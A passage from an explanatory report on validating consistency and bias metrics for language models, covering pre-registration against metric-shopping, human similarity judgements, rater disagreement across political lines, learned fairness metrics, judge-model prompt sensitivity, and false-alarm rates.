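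Choosing the formula after seeing the results lets a developer favor its own model. The companies behind GPT-5.5, Gemini and Mistral could each pick a reasonable-sounding rule from the tables above and announce that their model came first. This is easier with more metrics. If two models are equally good and a developer tries five independent metrics, its model has a 97% chance of being ahead on at least one. A company can also choose among prompts and report only the format that makes its model look least biased, which Gan and colleagues call prompt-shopping. In their data, this could mean reporting 6% when another format gives 78%.

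The usual remedy is to publish the prompts, metrics, weights, minimums and choice of judge before running the test. Jeong and colleagues suggest a similar approach for new releases, in which an auditor registers the checks in advance and then looks for changes from the previous version. If the tester thinks of a better metric later, the report can include it, labeled as a later addition. The tester can also report how much the weights could change before the ranking changed. GPT-5.5 keeps its lead only within a narrow range of weights, so readers have reason not to rely on it.

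A registered formula can still be a bad one, and a developer who knows the formula can train a model to score well on it. The tester can keep some prompts secret and add at least one measure that the developer didn't train for. The policy questions that Phan and colleagues put to their own model were such a measure, and they revealed the shift in its stance.

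## Checking a metric against human judgement

Publishing a formula in advance stops a developer from picking whichever metric makes its model look best, but it doesn't show that the metric measures what its name suggests. There is no list of correct distances between answers about rent caps, as there is of correct answers to a maths test, so researchers usually ask people how similar the answers are and check whether the metric matches their judgements. People disagree with one another, which limits what researchers can learn from this check.

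### Ratings, triplets and same-or-different questions

A tester can put the question to people in several forms:

| Form | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How similar are these two answers, from 0 to 5?" | Raters use the scale differently |
| Triplet | "Which of these two answers is closer to the third?" | Shows only the order of the distances |
| Same or different | "Do these two answers take the same position?" | Hides the size of a difference |

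Suppose one rater scores three pairs of answers 5, 4 and 2, and another scores them 4, 3 and 1. Their ratings all differ, but they put the pairs in the same order. Triplet questions, which ask which of two answers is closer to a third, would record only that shared order. However, there are many more triplets to judge, since 20 answers form 190 pairs and 3,420 triplets. Even a full set of triplets doesn't show whether the two closest answers are close enough to count as consistent.

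A same-or-different question shows directly whether people consider two answers the same, so it suits tests that require the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues asked their annotators a question of this kind. To get a graded score, a tester can ask ten people and use the share who say "same", but a share of 60% could mean either that the answers are fairly similar or that the question was unclear.

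As Goodman's argument implies, testers have to tell raters in what respect to compare two outputs. The answers "Yes, cities should cap rents" and "Yes, but only for five years" take the same side but propose different policies. If a tester asks only whether they are similar, some raters will compare the sides taken and others the policies proposed.

### How rater disagreement limits a metric

Suppose each rater misjudges 10% of same-or-different questions, independently of the others. Two raters then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and a perfect metric agrees with any one rater only 90% of the time. A tester who saw that 90% agreement and tried to raise it would be fitting the metric to one person's mistakes. The majority of three such raters is right 97% of the time, so using it as the standard makes good metrics easier to tell apart.

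Ratings have a similar limit. If two separate panels rate the same pairs and their average ratings have a correlation of R, a metric can be expected to reach a correlation of at most √R with either panel, provided the panels' errors are independent. With R = 0.64 the limit is 0.80, so a metric at 0.75 is nearly as good as the data can show. If R were 0.90, the limit would be 0.95 and the same metric would look mediocre. A metric can also agree with a panel better than another panel does (0.75 against 0.64 in the first case) without being better than people at judging similarity.

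A bias that all the raters share raises R without making them right, as Fleisher's warning about averaging implies. High agreement among raters therefore shows that a metric has a stable standard to match, but not that the standard is fair.

### When left and right raters differ

Political texts make this problem worse, because raters may disagree along political lines. The majority verdict can then depend on whom the tester recruits. Suppose a tester asks whether "Should cities stop greedy landlords?" and "Should cities cap rents?" mean the same thing, and 90% of left-wing raters say yes but only 20% of right-wing raters do. If the panel is 70% left-wing and 30% right-wing, 69% of raters say yes and the majority accepts the pair. If those shares are reversed, only 41% say yes and the majority rejects it.

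Averaging ratings doesn't help. If left-wing raters give the pair 5 and right-wing raters give it 1, the average is 3, a score that nobody gave. A tester can instead record each rater's politics and accept a pair only if a majority of each side accepts it, much as Stray looks for answers that both sides approve of. The rejected pairs are worth keeping as a separate set because they contain the loaded wording that a political test should look for. A metric checked only on uncontroversial pairs could handle such wording badly without anyone noticing.

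The tester should also report how often the metric agrees with each side's raters. If it matches left-wing raters 85% of the time and right-wing raters 65% of the time, it may reflect the left's view of what counts as the same. Right-wing raters may also have agreed less with one another on these pairs, so the tester should report the agreement within each group alongside these figures.

### The user baseline study

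The most direct comparison of consistency metrics with human judgement is *Estimating LLM Consistency* by Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025). They argue that a model is consistent to the degree that people see its responses as similar, so they collected people's judgements of similarity and used them as the baseline.

Fifty prompts came from CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, and 50 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts excluded coding questions, among others, because participants might not have been able to judge the replies. The prompts were divided among three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B), which gave ten responses to each. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so the 100 prompts produced 4,500 pairs, of which 2,938 were unique.

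The researchers recruited 2,976 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated five pairs on a six-point scale, which gave 14,880 ratings, or about five per pair. For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest rating and averaged the rest. They then compared people with automated metrics at these levels:

- pairs: how similar two responses are;
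- responses: how similar one response is, on average, to the other nine;
- prompts: the average of those ten scores, which is the model's consistency on that prompt.

They tested four metrics at the level of pairs. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compares embeddings of whole texts. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the human ratings.

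| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stories | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, real conversations | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, stories | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama, real conversations | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, stories | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real conversations | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

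No metric was best everywhere, and all did worse on real conversations. Wu and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated too much on artificial test questions. Repeated responses could be another reason. The paper describes calculating these correlations over all 4,500 pairs, including pairs of identical responses, which any metric scores correctly. Only 52% of Gemma's pairs and 56% of Llama's were unique, compared with 89% of Mistral's, and Mistral has the lowest correlations on the stories. The metrics may therefore be worse at judging responses that differ than the bottom row suggests.

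At the level of responses, the researchers added semantic entropy and several scores based on the probabilities a model gives its words. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that the metric and people would rank two random responses in the same order about 80% of the time. In the paper's closing comparison, a weighted combination of 16 probability-based scores had a correlation of 0.82, against 0.81 for USE. The combination needs only one response per prompt, but the researchers had to fit its weights to human ratings, and not every service reveals the probabilities.

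Wu and colleagues conclude that no automated method matched the user baseline, and recommend using human evaluation more widely. The correlations for pairs are hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the ratings are, because noise in the ratings limits how high a metric's correlation can go. If the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.75, a perfect metric could reach only about 0.87. The shortfall for whole prompts is stronger evidence against the metrics, because a prompt's score averages over 45 pairs, which cancels most of the random error in the ratings. The study used short responses, averaging 53 tokens, and didn't test a judge model, so it doesn't show how well judge models, today's usual method, would do on political essays.

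### Learning a metric from people

Instead of testing a ready-made metric against people, a tester can build one from their judgements. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a fair-minded arbiter who knows which cases are similar but can't state a formula. Numerical distances are hard for such a person to give consistently, so the method relies mainly on triplets. Applied to prompts, it would work like this:

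1. The tester picks a reference prompt, such as "Should cities cap rents?"
2. The arbiter answers triplet questions until a program has sorted all the other prompts by their distance from the reference.
3. The arbiter gives numerical distances for the nearest and farthest prompts. The program splits the list in half and asks again wherever the two ends of a stretch differ by more than a chosen error α.
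4. The program estimates the distance between any two prompts as the difference between their distances from the reference.

For 1,000 prompts, this takes about 10,000 triplets and at most a few hundred numerical distances, instead of 499,500. By the triangle inequality, the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than α, but it can be far too small. If "Should cities cap rents for pensioners?" and "Should cities cap taxi fares?" are both 0.30 from the reference, the method estimates the distance between them as zero, although it could be as large as 0.60. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several references and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

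This guarantee helps a developer more than a tester. A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the learned distances also satisfies it under the true ones, apart from the small error. But a model that fails may fail only because the learned distance is too small. A tester can get an upper limit from the same inequality by adding the two prompts' distances from the reference instead of subtracting them. If the prompts lie 0.10 and 0.30 from the reference, the true distance between them is from 0.20 to 0.40. An answer distance of 0.15 then certainly passes, 0.50 certainly fails, and 0.30 could do either.

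All this requires a single arbiter, or several who always agree, whose judgements are consistent and never change. Ilvento also gives a version in which the arbiter may call two distances "too close to call", but this makes the errors larger. This version would help Fleisher's admissions committee if the gap that the committee can't judge is small. A deeper problem is that people's judgements may break the triangle inequality, as Tversky's Jamaica example suggests, and then neither limit holds. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) raises this possibility and gives a method that learns from human feedback without assuming a metric.

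Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from existing embeddings and learn which differences between them should count. With two coordinates, a simple case of their distance is

a × (difference in the first)² + b × (difference in the second)².

Suppose the first coordinate shows whether the user is a tenant or a landlord, and the second shows which policy the prompt is about. Two prompts that differ by 0.8 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second are 0.65 apart if both weights are 1, but only 0.01 apart if a, the weight on the first coordinate, is zero. The paper offers two ways to find the weights.

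FACE learns a metric from groups of items that people judge to be comparable. It finds the directions in which the members of a group differ most and ignores them when measuring distance. This method uses the data efficiently, but it depends on raters grouping items correctly. If they put questions and their negations in the same groups, FACE could learn to ignore negation.

EXPLORE uses raters' yes-or-no answers about whether two items are comparable. It assumes that the probability of a yes is 2 / (1 + eᵈ), where d is the distance between the items. That probability is 100% at d = 0, about 54% at d = 1 and about 9% at d = 3. A program then finds the weights in the distance metric that best explain the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE where raters disagree or make mistakes, which is likely with political prompts.

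The proven limit on FACE's error has two parts. The first falls by about half when people supply four times as much data. The second stays the same however much data they supply, and depends on how much irrelevant differences within groups vary compared with relevant ones. If the irrelevant differences vary 11 times as much, the second part is at most 0.1. If they vary only twice as much, its limit is 1, which is the largest error possible, so the proof guarantees nothing. Even a small error shows only that FACE has recovered the raters' standard.

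In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Dorner, Peychev and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether software that detects toxic comments should treat two versions of a comment alike. Programs, including OpenAI's GPT-3, had rewritten the comments to mention a different demographic group. The crowdworkers were asked about treatment instead of similarity, because similarity ratings don't show whether two texts deserve the same response. Calling a film "so gay" instead of "so old" changes only one word, but only "so gay" is plainly toxic.

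The crowdworkers accepted more than 75% of the proposed pairs. A majority vote settled disagreements in the evaluation, and a language model trained on the verdicts predicted verdicts for the remaining pairs. To save money, the researchers asked people mainly about pairs where this model was least certain. The approach can capture rules that no weighting of an embedding can express, but it returns a yes or no instead of a graded distance, and it has no mathematical guarantee. A tester can trust it only as far as it agrees with people on pairs outside its training data. Majority voting also brings back the problem that the result depends on who is on the panel.

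### Judge models as instruments

Hua and colleagues found that using a judge model removed most of the apparent differences in accuracy between prompt templates. But a judge model is also prompted, so its judgements may depend on how the tester words the instructions.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how much rewording an instruction changes a judge model's answers. It tested 25 judge models on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge received every item under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also received an identical prompt twice, to show how often it contradicted itself without any rewording. The effect of rewording is the agreement between identical prompts minus the agreement between wordings.

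| Task | Options | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check a fact | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Judges from one company tend to share training data and methods, so they aren't independent evidence. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than two points only for coherence and fact-checking. They chose the two-point threshold after seeing some of the results.

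The subtraction can make an inconsistent judge look good. One set-up of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 0.2 points on coherence when the wording changed, but it gave the same rating to an identical prompt only 63% of the time, so there was little agreement for the new wording to reduce. The averages in the table therefore leave out any judge that gave the same rating to an identical prompt less than 90% of the time on a task.

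Much of the instability on coherence came from the five-point scale, and most changes were by a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Stance scores often use five points too, so a tester who only needs to know which side an answer takes will usually get more reliable results by asking for the side than for a rating. Even the best judge matched the experts' coherence ratings only 45% of the time, and always answering 4 would have matched them 35% of the time. The expert ratings were rounded averages of three people's scores, so some of the errors may come from the ratings rather than the judges.

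Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a much larger effect. They tested five models as judges on 12 datasets, with five wordings of each instruction. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for any number of raters), was 0.89 when they repeated the same prompt. When the wording changed, it fell to 0.24 according to the text, but the average in the results table is 0.40. Ten people who rated 650 items under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they converted from the usual range of −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, still higher than the models' average of 0.40.

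The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and *JudgeSense*'s main score doesn't. A judge that answers yes to 90% of items under each of two wordings would give the same answer under both 82% of the time by chance. If it actually does so 90% of the time, it scores 0.90 on *JudgeSense*'s measure, but its kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

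In *Prompt Lottery*, rewording the judging instructions sometimes changed which model looked best. When judges scored factual answers from four models, the ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, but they never changed in one test of open-ended dialogue. The wordings' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.93, and more similar wordings didn't produce more similar verdicts (correlation −0.11). A small embedding distance between two sets of judging instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdicts will match.

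Subasic and colleagues recommend asking a judge the same question in several wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half of the answers agree. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.63, from 0.54 for a simple average of the answers. But the rule drops items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers kept those items and used the average for them, the correlation was higher than with the simple average alone on one dataset (0.61) and slightly lower on the other two. Most of the gain seems to come from dropping difficult items. Dropping them can be sensible, as long as the tester reports how many were dropped and has people read some of them.

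### When related models check one another

A consistency test may use language models to write the paraphrases, answer them and judge the answers. If one model does all three, its mistakes in one step can hide its mistakes in another. Suppose it treats "Should cities stop greedy landlords?" as a neutral paraphrase of the question about rent caps. It will include the pair in the test, answer both prompts the same way and judge the answers consistent. The pair will get a perfect score because no step in the test detects the loaded wording.

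*Prompt Lottery* has a mild form of this problem. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 helped check that the instructions were equivalent, and were then tested as judges using those same instructions. People also checked the instructions, so the result doesn't depend on the models alone. Bellibatlu and colleagues had models check their wordings and got unanimous approval, but discarded the check as circular because the models had consulted the program that generated the prompts. No independent person or model scored the final wordings, so some of the instability they measured could come from real differences in meaning.

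Judges from different companies can make similar mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *JudgeSense* cites work by Kohli in which the mistakes of nine judges from seven model families overlapped so much that the judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Agreement between judges can also hide a difference in standards, as it did when the GPT-5 and Claude graders assessed Llama 4. The tester therefore needs some verdicts from people who haven't seen the models' verdicts.

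### A checking procedure

Before using a metric to compare models, a tester can check it in several ways, the first of which is to repeat the measurement. An embedding distance should be the same each time, but a judge model's score may change, so the tester should run the judge twice on identical input, swap the order of the two answers and reword the instructions. The spread in the scores shows which differences between models are too small to report.

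Next comes a series of graded edits. The tester takes one answer, changes it by increasing amounts and checks that the distance grows. Some edits should have no effect at all. Here are invented results for two metrics applied to an essay in favour of rent caps:

| Edit to the essay | Should the distance grow? | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder two paragraphs | No | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Add "probably" to the conclusion | Slightly | 0.08 | 0.02 |
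| Support caps for five years only | More | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Oppose caps in the conclusion | Most | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Metric B is more sensitive to layout than to stance, so it can't measure stance, even if it correlates well with human judgements on ordinary pairs of responses. The tester chooses which edits count as larger, so raters from both sides should confirm that ranking.

The metric also has to work on realistic pairs of answers that people from both sides have already judged to match or differ. The set should contain both kinds, including difficult cases such as a short and a long answer with the same position. The tester can then calculate the metric's sensitivity (the share of inconsistent pairs it flags) and specificity (the share of consistent pairs it doesn't flag). The layout of the test mustn't reveal the correct answer. In an earlier, withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*, the correct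 option always came first, so a judge that always answered A looked perfect.

Finally, the tester can check whether the scores predict something that matters, such as whether answers are correct. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) did this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* for a score they call cross-contextual consistency. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured the distance between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is related to the energy distance. They then tested whether a smaller distance was associated with correct answers.

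The table shows the probability, averaged over 16 models, that a correct answer gets a higher consistency score than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, the table includes scores based on repeating the same prompt and on paraphrasing it.

| Benchmark | Repeated prompt | Paraphrases | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
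| HumanEval (code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

On every benchmark, paraphrasing did worse than repeating the prompt. Wu, Jiang and Aragam suggest that paraphrases written by a model can change the meaning of a question. The new score did best on all the benchmarks, but on school statistics it was only slightly better than guessing. That benchmark had a large group of questions on which models gave the same wrong answer whatever the context.

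Testing whether a metric predicts correctness is useful for factual questions, but a metric could measure consistency perfectly and still fail this test. Wu and colleagues treat consistency and correctness as separate properties for this reason. Questions about rent caps may have no correct answer, so the tester needs another outcome for the metric to predict. One option is to show each answer to a different group of readers, ask them what position the model takes, and check whether the metric predicts how much the groups' descriptions differ.

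### Why most alarms can be false

A metric can pass all these checks and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of a model's answer pairs are really inconsistent. In 1,000 pairs, the tester would typically see this:

| | Really inconsistent | Really consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
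| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, or about 32%. The metric wrongly flags just one tenth of the consistent pairs, but there are so many of these pairs that the false alarms outnumber the correct ones. If half the pairs were inconsistent, 90% of the same metric's alarms would be correct. A metric's alarms therefore become less reliable as models become more consistent, unless the metric improves too. A tester who validates a metric on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent pairs will greatly overestimate how often its alarms are correct in use.

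Having a person read each flagged pair removes most of the false alarms, but using a second metric is cheaper. If the second metric is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it will also flag about 40 of the 45 real cases and 10 of the 95 false alarms, so about 81% of the pairs flagged by both will be real cases. Two judges with similar training will make many of the same mistakes, so that percentage will be lower.

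The false alarms also distort the overall rate, since the metric flags 14% of pairs when only 5% are inconsistent. If the tester knows the metric's error rates, a formula corrects this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

Here the correction gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. This result is sensitive to errors in the estimated false alarm rate. If the tester got the 10% from 100 consistent pairs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 10%. With 2,000 consistent pairs and the other figures exact, the corrected rate would be between about 3% and 7%.
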